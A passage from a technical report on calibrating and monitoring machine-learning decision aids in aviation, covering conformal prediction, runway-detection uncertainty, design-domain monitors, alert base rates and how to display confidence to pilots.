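Similar trade-offs occur with real data. In the Airbus-led study *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) tested models that locate people's body joints in photographs. They rescaled each model's uncertainty, assuming that its errors followed a bell curve. For one model, this cut the mismatch between predicted and actual error sizes from 0.154 to 0.081, but raised the coverage error, which concerns how often the true position lies inside the predicted region,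 from 0.025 to 0.060. The models made more large errors than a bell curve predicts, and using a curve with heavier tails reduced the coverage error to 0.002. A supplier who rescaled with the bell curve and reported only the measure that improved would give a false picture.

### Comparing several models

An ensemble is a set of models trained separately for the same task, for example from different random starting points. The system gives them all the same input and compares their answers. Suppose five models rate an airport at 70%, 71%, 72%, 73% and 74% one night. On another night, with 19 knots of crosswind on an icy runway, they give 42%, 60%, 75%, 88% and 95%. The average is 72% both times, but the ratings are much further apart on the second night.

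On the first night, the models give similar estimates of the uncertainty, which suggests that it comes from the weather itself. On the second night, there are too few records to determine the answer, and each model extrapolates differently. If the adviser displayed only the ensemble's average, the crew could not see whether the models agreed.

Separately trained models make different mistakes. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) compared how accurately two detectors located the runway in each image and found no clear correlation. They also note that training several models takes extra resources. Running several models also takes more computing power on board.

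Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement. If all five models received the same outdated runway report, they could all rate a snow-covered runway at 96%. The average also needs the same calibration check as a single model's figure, because averaging does not ensure that it matches the observed rate.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction starts from a permitted error rate and works out how wide a range has to be to stay within it. It can be added to a finished model without retraining. The developers of the diversion adviser could use it for the crosswind on arrival, with a permitted error of 10%:

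1. Collect 199 past cases that played no part in training.
2. For each case, calculate the difference between the predicted and the actual crosswind.
3. Sort the 199 differences from smallest to largest.
4. Multiply 199 + 1 by 0.9, which gives 180, and take the 180th smallest difference as the limit. Suppose it is 10 knots.
5. Add the limit to each new prediction and subtract it. Tonight's prediction is 22 knots, so the range is 12 to 32 knots.

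The extra 1 in step 4 stands for tonight's flight. If its error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the order, the chance that it falls within the first 180 is 180 ÷ 200, or 90%. In general, the true value lies inside the range with a probability of at least 1 − α, where α is the permitted error rate. This holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve or the model is poor, although a poor model produces a wider range.

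The guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that every order of the 200 cases, past and new, is equally likely. Calibrating in summer and flying in winter would break this assumption. So would calibrating on ordinary arrivals, because crews divert more often in bad weather, when forecasting is harder. The developers need past cases from the situations in which crews will use the adviser.

Even with suitable data, the 90% is an average over all flights. The range might contain the actual wind on 760 of 800 flights in settled weather (95%) but on only 140 of 200 in changing weather (70%). Together, that is 900 of 1,000 flights, the stated 90%, but for a crew with a front ahead, there is a 30% chance that the wind falls outside the range. The developers could calibrate each kind of weather separately, but they can't do so for every combination of airport, fault and season, because each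 combination needs its own past cases.

The average also covers possible sets of calibration cases. With any one set of 199 cases, long-run coverage would usually be between 86% and 94%. Stricter targets need more data. To give any limit at all, the method needs at least nine cases for a permitted error of 10%, 99 for 1%, and 999,999 for one in a million. Conformal prediction can therefore support a wind range for a crew to consider, but it cannot on its own demonstrate the very low failure rates required of critical functions in aviation.

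### Uncertainty in vision-based landing

Developers of landing guidance have an advantage because they can measure its error afterwards against the runway's known position. Zouzou and colleagues applied conformal prediction to the first step, in which a detector draws a box around the runway. The next step needs the whole runway inside that box. On the usual measure, which accepts any box that overlaps the true one enough, the two detectors scored 97% and 98%. When the box also had to contain the entire runway, they scored about 1%.

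The team then set a permitted error of 30% and divided it equally among the four sides of the box. The enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 73.9% to 77.1% of cases, against a target of 70%, and the average margin per side was 7 to 12 pixels. On the stricter measure, the scores rose to between 53% and 57%. The method met its target, but cutting off part of the runway in about a quarter of cases would be unacceptable in a landing system. A lower permitted error would require larger boxes, which make it harder to locate the corners precisely.

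In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained networks to estimate the position of each runway corner, along with a standard deviation that indicates the likely error. The average error was 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, depending on the network. The standard deviations were slightly too small in the network they examined further, and they suggested increasing them by about 20% for safety-critical use.

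The team did not rely on these figures alone, because a network can report high confidence in a wrong answer about an unfamiliar image. Their system also calculates the aircraft position that best fits the four runway corners, then compares where the corners should appear from that position with where the network placed them. In one case, the network had placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close, and no aircraft position could fit all four corners. When the team introduced the same error across the validation images, the check clearly separated the faulty results from the normal ones. The check is less sensitive when the corner errors are correlated, and it can't detect the fault if all four corners move together in a way that still fits a real runway.

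Klushyn and colleagues added uncertainty estimates to a finished landing model without changing its predictions, which may avoid having to repeat its evaluation. The estimates were well calibrated in the camera image but less accurate after conversion into an aircraft position. At long range, small errors in the image become large errors in position, and the conversion treated the camera's settings as exact. For the diversion adviser, the equivalent mistake would be to calibrate the wind forecast and assume the airport percentage calculated from it is calibrated too.

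The most serious failure came in fog at Charlotte airport in the United States, in conditions unlike the training data. The model failed in several frames, and its uncertainty estimates did not consistently rise in those frames. Other navigation software that used those estimates would give the bad positions too much weight.

Satellite navigation handles such faults more strictly, and *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) adapts its method to cameras. A protection level is an upper bound on the error that holds with a specified probability even if a fault goes undetected. The system compares it with an alert limit, the largest error that is safe for the operation. If the alert limit is 10 metres to either side and the protection level is 7 metres, the guidance is available. If the protection level rises to 12 metres, the system reports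 that the guidance is unavailable and the pilot uses other instruments.

The protection level adds an allowance for normal noise to an allowance for a fault. Bruvik and colleagues calculate the fault allowance by finding the corner error that shifts the aircraft's estimated position most while disturbing the consistency check least. They then take the largest such error that the check could still miss with the permitted probability. Four corners give eight measurements for six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation, so the method can cover only one faulty corner at a time.

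The calculation also requires the rate at which faults occur. Satellite operators have years of records, but no calibrated fault statistics exist for neural networks that locate runway corners. Bruvik and colleagues assume that every corner has the same chance of a fault and that faults occur independently, but fog over the far end of a runway could easily affect two corners at once. Until someone measures the real fault rates, the protection level depends on these assumptions.

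### Language-model advisers

An assistant built on a large language model answers in text, which makes confidence harder to define. It might write that an airport is open, that the landing distance is 2,600 metres and that the weather is improving. Each claim can be right or wrong, so a single percentage for the whole answer has no obvious meaning.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes three ways to estimate a language model's confidence. Developers can use the model's probability for each word, prompt the model for a percentage, or ask the same question several times and measure how well the answers agree. None of these directly measures whether the answer is true. A word's probability depends partly on phrasing, since the model may split probability between "suitable" and "usable" even though both give the crew the same advice. The percentage is itself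 generated text, so it can be wrong too. If the model has learned a wrong runway length, its answers may all agree on the wrong figure.

Citing earlier work, Villavicencio and colleagues report that current methods often still assign too much confidence to wrong answers, although asking the model to reason step by step can make its stated percentages more faithful. In their own experiment, they gave 192 participants eight difficult medical questions along with answers from OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. An uncertainty score for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own answers but did not make them agree with the model more often. Marking the uncertainty of individual words did increase agreement. Scores for each reasoning step led people to do less checking elsewhere. No version reliably improved accuracy.

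These participants were not pilots, and gpt-4o-mini is a small, older model. The word-level scores came from computed probabilities, while the others came from percentages the model wrote, so the study can't separate the effect of detail from the effect of how the scores were produced. It is still a reason not to assume that more confidence information makes people more careful.

A language-model adviser would be easier to check if it had to choose an airport from a fixed list. Developers could then compare stated and observed rates as they would for any other adviser. They would have to repeat the comparison whenever they changed the model, its instructions or its data sources.

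### What to require before a pilot sees the figure

The applicant should first define what the percentage predicts. For the diversion adviser, that is whether the airport will be usable on arrival. The applicant should then test the number shown on the screen, after all processing and rounding, on cases not used in training or calibration.

The applicant and the regulator should agree on limits for calibration error before the test. They could decide, for example, that figures of 85% and above may be at most 3 points too high. At a true rate of 90%, chance typically moves the result for 200 outputs by about 2 points, so testing this limit would take many more outputs. Very high figures need even more evidence. To support 99%, the developers would need about 300 cases without a failure. If they have fewer, the adviser should display no figure higher than the data can support.

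The results should also be reported separately for the conditions in which an error would do most harm, such as snow, changing weather and an aircraft fault. No percentage should be given for a condition with too few cases to check, or for any flight outside the design domain.

Collecting these cases is harder for the diversion adviser than for landing guidance. Crews land at one airport and never find out whether the others would have been usable. They also avoid airports that look doubtful, so a record of actual landings would make the adviser seem better than it is. The developers can use weather and runway reports to work out whether the other airports would have been usable, but they should tell the regulator which outcomes they reconstructed.

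If the percentage fails these tests, the adviser should leave it out but can still rank the airports and show the expected wind, the landing distance and its reasons.

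## Detecting conditions outside the design domain

The adviser's confidence figures are reliable only in conditions like those in which the developers tested them, so a separate monitor has to check in flight whether current conditions are similar enough. The developers must therefore define the design domain in quantities that an onboard computer can read.

### From a description to parameters

EASA expects applicants to define a design domain but does not prescribe how. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), proposes a method. Developers begin with a concept of operations, which describes in plain language who will use the system, for which tasks and in which situations. They derive the operational domain of the whole system from this description. They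 then divide the system's work into functions, mark those that a learned model will perform, and write an ODD for each model.

The operational design domain (ODD) is set out in a table. Each row lists a condition, whether the domain includes or excludes it, and its permitted values. Two more columns record how often each value occurs in the data and which sensor or other component supplies it. The frequencies matter because a range alone can overstate how well the data cover it. A training set with 10,000 landings in crosswinds below 15 knots and six above 35 knots would appear in the table as "0 to 40 knots".

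Werner and colleagues tried the method on an experimental collision-avoidance system, in which neural networks compress a large table of precalculated advice to pilots. The whole system works between 10,000 and 66,000 feet, but the network that gives vertical advice uses only the difference in height between two aircraft, so its ODD needs a different range. Each aircraft may climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and the network's time horizon is 60 seconds. Two aircraft can close a height gap of at most 10,000 feet in that time, so the ODD limits the height difference to 10,000 feet.

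For horizontal advice, the team's ODD has 16 parameters. An earlier ODD for the same task, from the research project MLEAP, has six and omits the type of aircraft, so a monitor that used it would accept a helicopter. DLR's method treats conditions missing from the system's table as having no effect, and the developers have to validate that assumption. The DLR example also specifies a pilot reaction time of zero seconds and no GPS error, which no real flight would match. These are simplifications for research, but a monitor in a real product would have to reject every flight or ignore those rows.

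Werner and colleagues acknowledge that their table cannot represent limits that depend on one another or change over time. The diversion adviser needs one such dependency because its crosswind limit is lower on snow and ice. Its developers could use five parameters and add the dependency to the last one.

| Parameter | Permitted values | Source in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the airport | Europe | Navigation database |
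| Age of the weather report | Less than 60 minutes | Time stamp on the report |
| Aircraft faults | None, or one from the fixed list | The aircraft's own fault monitoring |
| Runway surface | Dry, wet, snow or ice | Runway report from the airport |
| Forecast crosswind on arrival | Up to 40 knots on a dry or wet runway, up to 20 knots on snow or ice | Weather forecast and runway direction |

A second hydraulic fault puts the adviser's whole ranking of airports outside the design domain. Ice and a 30-knot crosswind at one airport affect only that airport's score, because the adviser scores each airport separately.

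The last row refers to the forecast the model receives, not the wind the crew will encounter. A forecast of 18 knots on ice is inside the domain even if the actual wind could be between 8 and 28 knots. The confidence figure should account for that spread.

### Rules and statistical checks

A rule compares measured or reported values with the limits in the table. Engineers can test it just below and just above each limit, and when a condition fails a rule, the reason is clear. But rules cover only the listed parameters. For example, rain at −2°C on a runway the airport reports as wet, with a 15-knot crosswind, would pass every rule, even though the rain may freeze on the surface and the training data may contain hardly any rain below freezing.

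A statistical check that compares the inputs with the training data could flag this combination without a rule for it. Researchers call inputs that differ from the training data out-of-distribution. Such checks give evidence that an input is unusual rather than a definite yes or no, as Cima and colleagues point out, and the developers decide how much evidence should trigger an alert.

Images are especially hard to compare with the training data. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, so developers usually condense it into a few properties first. If they choose properties that people understand, such as brightness, they may leave out something important. Letting another neural network learn what to extract may catch more, but it makes an alert harder to explain.

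Automatic corrections can hide a problem from the monitor. Cima and colleagues give the example of software that brightens a dark image. The brightness is then within its limits, but the detail that the camera failed to record is still missing. The diversion adviser would have the same problem if it replaced a missing wind report with the seasonal average. The monitor should check the data before any correction is applied.

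A statistical check can also accept conditions that the rules exclude. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, found that only 64% of their initial 12,212 synthetic landing images were inside the domain they had defined for a runway detector, and they removed the rest before training. A statistical check based on all the images would have learned to treat conditions outside the domain as normal.

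### Three monitors for a runway detector

The statistical check that Dario and colleagues built examines each image before the runway detector processes it:

1. Measure four properties of every training image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of visible edges.
2. Fit a curve to the values of each property. The team used the beta distribution, which can take many shapes between two fixed ends.
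3. Set limits that cut off the rarest values, for example the most extreme 1%.
4. In operation, measure the same four properties of each new image.
5. Reject the image if any property is outside its limits.

The limits in step 3 determine how many normal images the check rejects. If they exclude the lowest 1% and highest 1% of normal values for each property, checking one property rejects 2% of normal images. Checking four independent properties would reject 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%. The method also checks each property separately, so it accepts unusual combinations of ordinary values.

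The team added a rule-based monitor for the aircraft's position and attitude, and another that checks for unusual values inside the detector. They built the second monitor by recording the detector's internal values during correct detections, grouping them and setting limits around each group. They then tested all three on 2,212 images of 79 runways that were not in the detector's training data. The results below are per 100 images.

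| Monitor | Wrong outputs caught | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Domain rules | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Statistical check of the image | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Check inside the detector | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

The three monitors together caught about half of the wrong outputs, but rejected three correct outputs for each wrong one they caught. This hardly improved reliability, since the detector was wrong on 20% of all images and on about 18% of those that passed every monitor. Of the images that failed the domain rules, 22% had wrong outputs, so rejecting images at random would have worked almost as well. The rules are still useful because they keep the detector within the conditions its developers chose for it, even if it sometimes works outside them.

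The team then degraded the images with fog, noise, blur and excess brightness. In the heaviest fog, the statistical check caught 96% of the wrong outputs, but only by rejecting 95% of all images. With a medium frosted blur, the detector's error rate rose from 20% to 39%, yet the check was no more likely to reject blurred images than clear ones, rejecting 19% of each. The domain rules could not detect any of the degradations, because the aircraft's position and attitude were unchanged. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors still reject too many good outputs for use in safety-critical systems.

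### Domain status and output confidence

The confidence figure is based on tests inside the design domain, and the domain status shows whether those tests apply to the current conditions. An adviser therefore needs both signals, which can combine in four ways.

| Domain status | Output confidence | Meaning for the diversion adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Inside | High | Tests support the figure. At 96%, about 4 in 100 such airports will still prove unusable. |
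| Inside | Low | Tests support the doubt. At 55%, about 45 in 100 such airports will prove unusable. |
| Outside | Low | The airport may be usable or not, and no test shows how often. The low figure does not measure the risk. |
| Outside | High | The recommendation looks dependable but has no test evidence behind it. |

High confidence outside the design domain is dangerous because it gives the crew no reason to check the advice. Suppose the training data contains only single hydraulic faults, each of which adds 200 metres to the landing distance. After two faults, the model might add 400 metres when the aircraft has lost most of its braking and needs an extra 1,000. The adviser could then show 94% confidence for an airport whose runway is hundreds of metres too short. Better calibration would not correct this, because the calibration cases contain no double faults either.

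A model's confidence does not reliably fall in unfamiliar conditions, as the landing model showed in the fog at Charlotte. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes one such failure, in which an image can look valid and produce a confident output even though the model has not found the features it normally relies on. The paper proposes checking for those features inside the model and discarding the output if they are absent.

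Combining the confidence score and the out-of-domain warning into one number would hide the reason for doubt. If the adviser cut its confidence from 94% to 60% whenever it left its design domain, as with two hydraulic faults, the crew would see the same number they might see for an airport with a front approaching. A newer wind report could resolve the doubt about the front, but not the doubt caused by the hydraulic faults.

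### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose 1 in 1,000 uses of the adviser is outside the design domain, and the monitor detects 95% of these cases but raises a false alarm in 1% of the uses inside the domain. In 100,000 uses, the monitor would detect 95 of the 100 cases outside the domain and raise 999 false alarms in the other 99,900. Only 95 of the 1,094 alerts, or about 9%, would be true.

The general formula is:

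Share of true alerts = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of uses outside the domain, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. False alarms outnumber true ones because there are 999 uses inside the domain for each one outside.

A pilot who opened the adviser on 600 flights a year would see six or seven alerts a year, with a true one about every 21 months. The developers can change how often alerts appear by adjusting the threshold, the amount of evidence that triggers an alert. The rates below are invented but show the usual trade-off, again for 100,000 uses.

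| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Domain exits missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 1 | 4,995 | 2% |
| Medium | 95% | 1% | 5 | 999 | 9% |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 20 | 100 | 44% |

An alert is much more likely to be true with the high threshold, but the monitor misses four times as many domain exits as with the medium one. The choice of threshold depends on how much harm missed exits and false alarms each do. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) reports that designers of mine-hunting sonar accept many false alarms to avoid missing a mine, although those false alarms may reduce operators' trust. To keep 95% detection and still have half of the alerts true, the adviser's monitor would need a false alarm rate below 0.1%. Rules on reliable measurements might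 achieve that, but the statistical check on runway images is far from doing so.

The share of alerts that are true also varies between flights. Crews divert more often in severe weather or after a fault, when conditions outside the domain are more common. If 1 use in 20 were outside the domain in those situations, 83% of alerts would be true with the same monitor and threshold. An applicant who reported only the average of 9% would understate how reliable the alerts are in the situations where they matter most.

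The detection rate is harder to establish than the false alarm rate. Developers can measure false alarms on ordinary flights, but to measure detection they have to choose which conditions outside the domain to test. In the runway experiment, the statistical check rejected 19% to 100% of degraded images, depending on the type and strength of the degradation. A claim of 95% detection therefore means little without a list of the conditions tested.

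### How misses and false alarms change behaviour

A monitor's errors also affect how people respond to it. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) asked 68 participants to monitor simulated drones using a collision-avoidance aid. The aid was correct either every time or 70% of the time, according to *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, a set of slides by co-author Yamani (2025). For some participants, the aid's errors were mostly missed conflicts, and for others they were mostly false alarms.

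The researchers measured compliance (agreeing with the aid when it gives a warning) and reliance (agreeing with it when it is silent). Participants complied less with the aid that gave false alarms and relied less on the one that missed conflicts. *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006) had described a similar pattern, but the difference might have arisen simply because false alarms are easier to notice. Jackson and colleagues made the two kinds of error equally noticeable and still found the difference in behaviour, although both kinds reduced trust by a similar amount. A questionnaire about trust would therefore not show an applicant whether a monitor was reducing compliance or reliance.

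For the diversion adviser, the results suggest that frequent false alarms would lead crews to dismiss domain alerts, while known misses would make them doubt the adviser even when there was no alert. The size of either effect is uncertain because the experiment was a simulated drone task, and Yamani calls error rates of about 30% unrealistically high. Earlier research cited in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* estimates that an aid may be worse than none if its reliability is below about 70–75%, and the imperfect aid was already at that level. The domain monitor in the base-rate example is right in 99% of uses, even though 91% of its alerts are false. The drone study does not show whether pilots would respond to the monitor's overall accuracy or to its share of false alerts.

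Crews would also get poorer feedback on the flight deck. A crew who get an alert and land safely may count it as false, even if the adviser was outside its domain and happened to be right. If the monitor misses a domain exit, the crew are unlikely to find out unless something goes wrong. Crews could therefore learn to dismiss alerts more quickly than they learn to distrust the absence of an alert.

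### Delay, flicker and missing measurements

A rule can react only when new data arrives. If an airport issues runway reports every 30 minutes, the monitor can keep accepting an outdated report for almost 30 minutes after snow begins to settle. The developers could lower the maximum report age to 15 minutes during snowfall, but many airports would then be outside the domain half of the time.

Repeating a check before alerting the crew also delays the alert. If the monitor checks every minute and requires three failures in a row, it ignores a single corrupted reading but alerts the crew two minutes after the first failure. Repetition does little against false alarms with a lasting cause, such as a harmless but unusual winter evening, which will look just as unusual at all three checks. Cima and colleagues make a related distinction for image models between isolated errors, which may disappear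 in the next frame, and errors in conditions with little training data, which tend to persist.

The developers should also state the false alarm rate per flight rather than per check. With a check every minute and an independent 1% chance of a false alarm each time, 45% of one-hour flights would have at least one. Successive checks are rarely independent, so developers can measure the real rate only on recorded or simulated flights.

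An alert can flicker when conditions are near a limit. If the limit for crosswind on an icy runway is 20 knots and the forecast changes from 19 knots to 21, back to 19 and then to 22, the alert will appear, disappear and appear again. The developers can prevent this by starting the alert above 20 knots and clearing it only after the forecast has stayed below 17 knots for five minutes. The alert will then sometimes stay on after conditions return to the domain, which adds to the false alarms. Starting the alert at 23 knots would also reduce flicker, but it would let the crew use the adviser in winds for which it has too little data.

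Some conditions have no sensor to measure them. Dario and colleagues defined their domain as clear daylight without fog or rain, but their images came with no weather records, so the rules could check only position and attitude. Werner and colleagues note that developers may have to record such conditions while collecting training data even if nothing on the aircraft will measure them later. The diversion adviser depends on an airport inspection for the condition of the runway surface. Software could infer likely snow from temperature and precipitation, or ask the crew what they have heard on the radio. If neither gives an answer, the status should be "unknown", because a monitor that treated missing data as "inside domain" would be most permissive about the airports that report least.

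Other conditions may be missing from the domain. For example, a strike by airport fire crews can make an airport unusable for an airliner even when all five parameters are within their limits and the weather is ordinary. Adding a separate monitor for every such case would eventually produce a second system as complex as the first. Cima and colleagues argue that, at that point, developers can probably build a more reliable system by putting the complexity into the monitored system itself. For the diversion adviser, that would mean adding fire cover to the data it uses to rank airports, so that it does not recommend the affected airport.

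## Displaying confidence and uncertainty to pilots

A calibrated percentage helps only if pilots can read and act on it in the time they have. The display's designer first has to decide whether to show confidence at all. The pilots' associations want it shown beside every option, while EASA leaves the choice to the applicant. The best evidence that showing confidence helps pilots comes from a twenty-year-old simulator experiment.

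### The icing experiment

Deters, Dimock and Selig, who worked on a flight simulator for icing, describe two ways ice can upset an aircraft. Ice on the horizontal tail can pitch the nose down without any command from the pilot, and ice on the wing can disturb the air near the ailerons and roll the aircraft. Pilots lower the nose to recover from a wing stall but raise it to recover from a tail stall, so a wrong diagnosis can make the upset worse.

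McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave pilots a neural-network decision aid for detecting and handling icing. Thirty instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 approaches in a motion-base simulator. The researchers told one group only the aid's overall reliability, which Price (2012) gives as 70% in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*. The other group saw a confidence trend display, a line graph of the aid's current confidence and its recent history, which Price describes as covering the previous four trials.

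Pilots with the trend display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls than pilots without it. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Price also reports that the group without the display made twice as many errors on the main task and more often followed the aid when it was wrong, especially under high workload.

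The pilots also had to watch a panel for an equipment failure, which occurred once per session. Everyone in both groups missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the trend display did not demand extra attention, but Price points out that a task that everyone fails can't show a difference between the groups. How much attention the display demands is therefore still unknown.

McGuirl's publication list at the US Air Force Institute of Technology (AFIT) includes two 2003 conference papers that he wrote with Sarter on the same idea. They are forerunners of the 2006 article, so an applicant who cites all three should not count them as three independent confirmations.

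The experiment supports showing confidence in the case at hand instead of an overall reliability figure, and the neural network's age matters little to that comparison. Other features of the study make it less applicable to the diversion adviser. McGuirl and Sarter defined system confidence as an accurate prediction of the aid's accuracy, which today's networks often fail to provide. The pilots could feel within seconds that a recovery was not working, whereas a crew flying towards an unsuitable airport may not find out for twenty minutes. The study's pilots practised with the aid over 28 approaches, while an airline pilot may divert only a few times in a decade. The pilots who did better saw both the current confidence and its history, so it is unclear which of the two helped.

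### When confidence information fails to help

People can follow a confidence figure closely and still decide badly. Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009), asked 41 students to look for enemy targets in simulated radar images, each shown for one second. An aid then displayed its confidence that a target was present, as a percentage inside a coloured bar. In each set of 24 clear images, participants reported a target 18.4 times on average when the aid displayed 75% confidence, 12.5 times at 50% and 8.2 times at 25%.

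Spain and Bliss took this as evidence of better trust calibration, but they also found more false alarms. When the aid was 75% confident and the clear image contained no target, participants reported one 63% of the time, compared with 36% without the aid. Some increase was reasonable, because targets were more common in those trials. However, the reported averages imply that participants were right on only about 70% of the clear images at this confidence level. They would have been right on 75% if they had reported a target every time. They seem to have rejected the aid about as often as would be expected from its 75% confidence, but they weren't good enough at recognizing when it was wrong.

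A crew could do the same with the diversion adviser. Rejecting a quarter of the airports shown at 75% helps only if the crew can tell which ones will prove unusable, and the percentage alone doesn't help them do that.

The aid's reputation also affected how often participants reported a target. With blurred images and 75% confidence, they reported one 20.3 times out of 24 if the researchers had described the aid as an expert system, and 17.8 times if they had described it as obsolete. Marketing names and introductory briefings could similarly change how pilots interpret the adviser's figures.

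In Price's own experiment, showing confidence information did not measurably change trust or performance. She recruited 100 people aged 18 to 27 and gave them 45 seconds to choose a prescription drug plan from a table of 15, with advice from a decision aid. One group saw no confidence information, and the others saw a number, a pie chart, a category or a cartoon face. In half of the trials, the aid's confidence matched its accuracy. In the other half, the aid was right 67% of the time whatever confidence it displayed. Price doubts that participants used the confidence information at all.

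She suggests the type of task may be crucial. Comparing 15 plans in 45 seconds already takes all of a person's attention, so one more item to consider may not help. The participants were not pilots, and nobody was at risk. But a crew comparing airports while dealing with a fault is also short of attention, so a benefit found in icing recovery may not carry over to diversions.

An applicant should therefore show a confidence figure only if tests support it and the crew can act on it, for example by asking for a new wind report. Otherwise, it is more useful to show the wind, the landing distance and the age of the data without one.

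### What the figure refers to

An unlabeled "72%" beside an airport could mean the chance that the airport will be usable, the chance that it is the best choice, or the quality of the adviser's data. These can differ widely. If five airports are each 95% likely to be usable, the adviser may have little basis for calling any one of them the best.

Price's example of a satellite navigation device shows how easily a confidence figure can include data quality. The device's confidence is high when it receives many strong satellite signals and its maps are less than six months old. Good inputs make a correct route more likely, but "90% signal quality" does not mean that 90% of routes are correct. Similarly, if the adviser has fresh reports of rapidly changing weather, its data quality is high, but the chance of a usable airport may still be low.

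The adviser's figure is most useful if it means the chance that the airport will be usable on arrival, the same meaning used to test the figures. The display should state this, including the time. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) gives an example from a simulated dogfight in which software flies the aircraft and a pilot can take over. "W30: 75" on the pilot's head-mounted display means a 75% chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. The label is cryptic, but it includes both the outcome and the period.

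The designer must also choose between one confidence figure per airport and separate figures for wind, runway and fuel. Separate figures would show which factor is uncertain, but they could also make crews feel that the checking has been done. Villavicencio and colleagues tested this kind of display with lay participants answering medical questions. Those who saw an uncertainty score for each reasoning step opened the links provided for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no uncertainty information. They also searched the web for 25% of the questions, compared with 34%. This is a reason to show wind, runway and fuel as facts to check instead of as further percentages.

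### Number, word, category, range or trend

| Format | Example for the adviser | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 72% | Easy to compare and to test | Suggests more precision than the data support |
| Word | "Probably usable" | Quick to read | Pilots may attach different probabilities to it |
| Category | Middle of three bands | Can match a set of actions | Hides differences within a band and exaggerates those at its edge |
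| Range | Crosswind 12 to 32 knots, limit 25 | Gives the crew something to monitor | Pilots may take the ends for firm limits |
| Trend | Forecast crosswind up 6 knots in 30 minutes | Shows whether the situation is getting worse | Takes space, and random changes can look like a trend |

Numbers are easier to read than some designers fear. In another experiment, Price timed 29 lay participants as they rated confidence as low, medium or high from 11 different displays. They took an average of 1.03 seconds with a bar containing a number and 1.52 seconds with colour alone. When they also had to do a matching task, a pie chart took 1.98 seconds without a number and 1.60 with one. These differences are small, and none of the formats Price tested later changed how much people trusted the aid. Displays must be quick to read, but reading speed is a weak measure of decision quality.

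People also tend to like percentages. In *Uncertainty on Display* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025), 26 people in virtual reality crossed a road in front of a driverless car. The car showed its confidence either as a percentage on its front or through uneven braking, and participants found the percentage clearer and preferred it. But the car always stopped, so the study can't show whether the percentage would have kept anyone from stepping out at the wrong moment.

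Pilots are used to some forms of probability, such as the "PROB30" and "PROB40" labels in airport forecasts, which mean a 30% or 40% chance of the stated conditions. Familiarity with these figures does not mean that pilots can combine them or weigh them against other risks.

The best combination for the adviser seems to be a percentage rounded to the nearest ten, followed by the range of values behind the main doubt. Rounding stops crews from reading meaning into the difference between 72% and 69%, and crews can use the range to decide what to ask about. If the applicant prefers categories, each one still needs a tested success rate, and its boundaries should fall where the crew would act differently.

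The trend display needs adapting for the diversion adviser. The icing experiment could usefully show a history of the aid's last few trials because they came in quick succession. The adviser's last few diversions would have happened to other crews, months earlier and at other airports. Tonight's crew needs to know whether the forecast wind at this airport has risen over the last half hour.

### When to show it

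One option is to show confidence only when it is likely to change the pilot's mind. Taylor reports that some pilots in the dogfight trials wanted to see the indicator of the tactical situation only when they were on the defensive. He also cites an experiment by Okamura and Yamada (2020), who recommend giving users a cue only when their trust is clearly wrong. They define trusting a system too much as believing it is better at the task than you are when it is worse.

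The diversion adviser could not easily apply that test, because it has no measure of how well the crew choose airports. It could instead display a confidence figure only when confidence is low. Crews would then learn to treat the absence of a figure as approval, even though an airport at 96% confidence can still turn out to be covered in snow. Displaying the figure all the time avoids this, but pilots may stop noticing it.

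Another approach is to ask pilots for their own view before showing them the system's advice. *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a position paper by Marusich, Files and colleagues from the US Army's research laboratory, collects studies of advice that appears late, on demand, or only after the user has made an initial decision. In one study, people searching images missed less when the computer's suggestions came after their own search. Such a delay would suit the cruise, when pilots have time to pick an airport and then compare it with the ranking. It would be dangerous with smoke in the cabin, when the ranking should appear at once.

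Marusich and colleagues also warn that people's trust changes more slowly than a system's reliability and falls more after a failure than it rises after a success. A crew who have seen the adviser perform well all winter may not adjust quickly to a sudden drop in its confidence figure. Showing the cause, such as a new snow report, next to the figure may help because pilots already know how to respond to snow.

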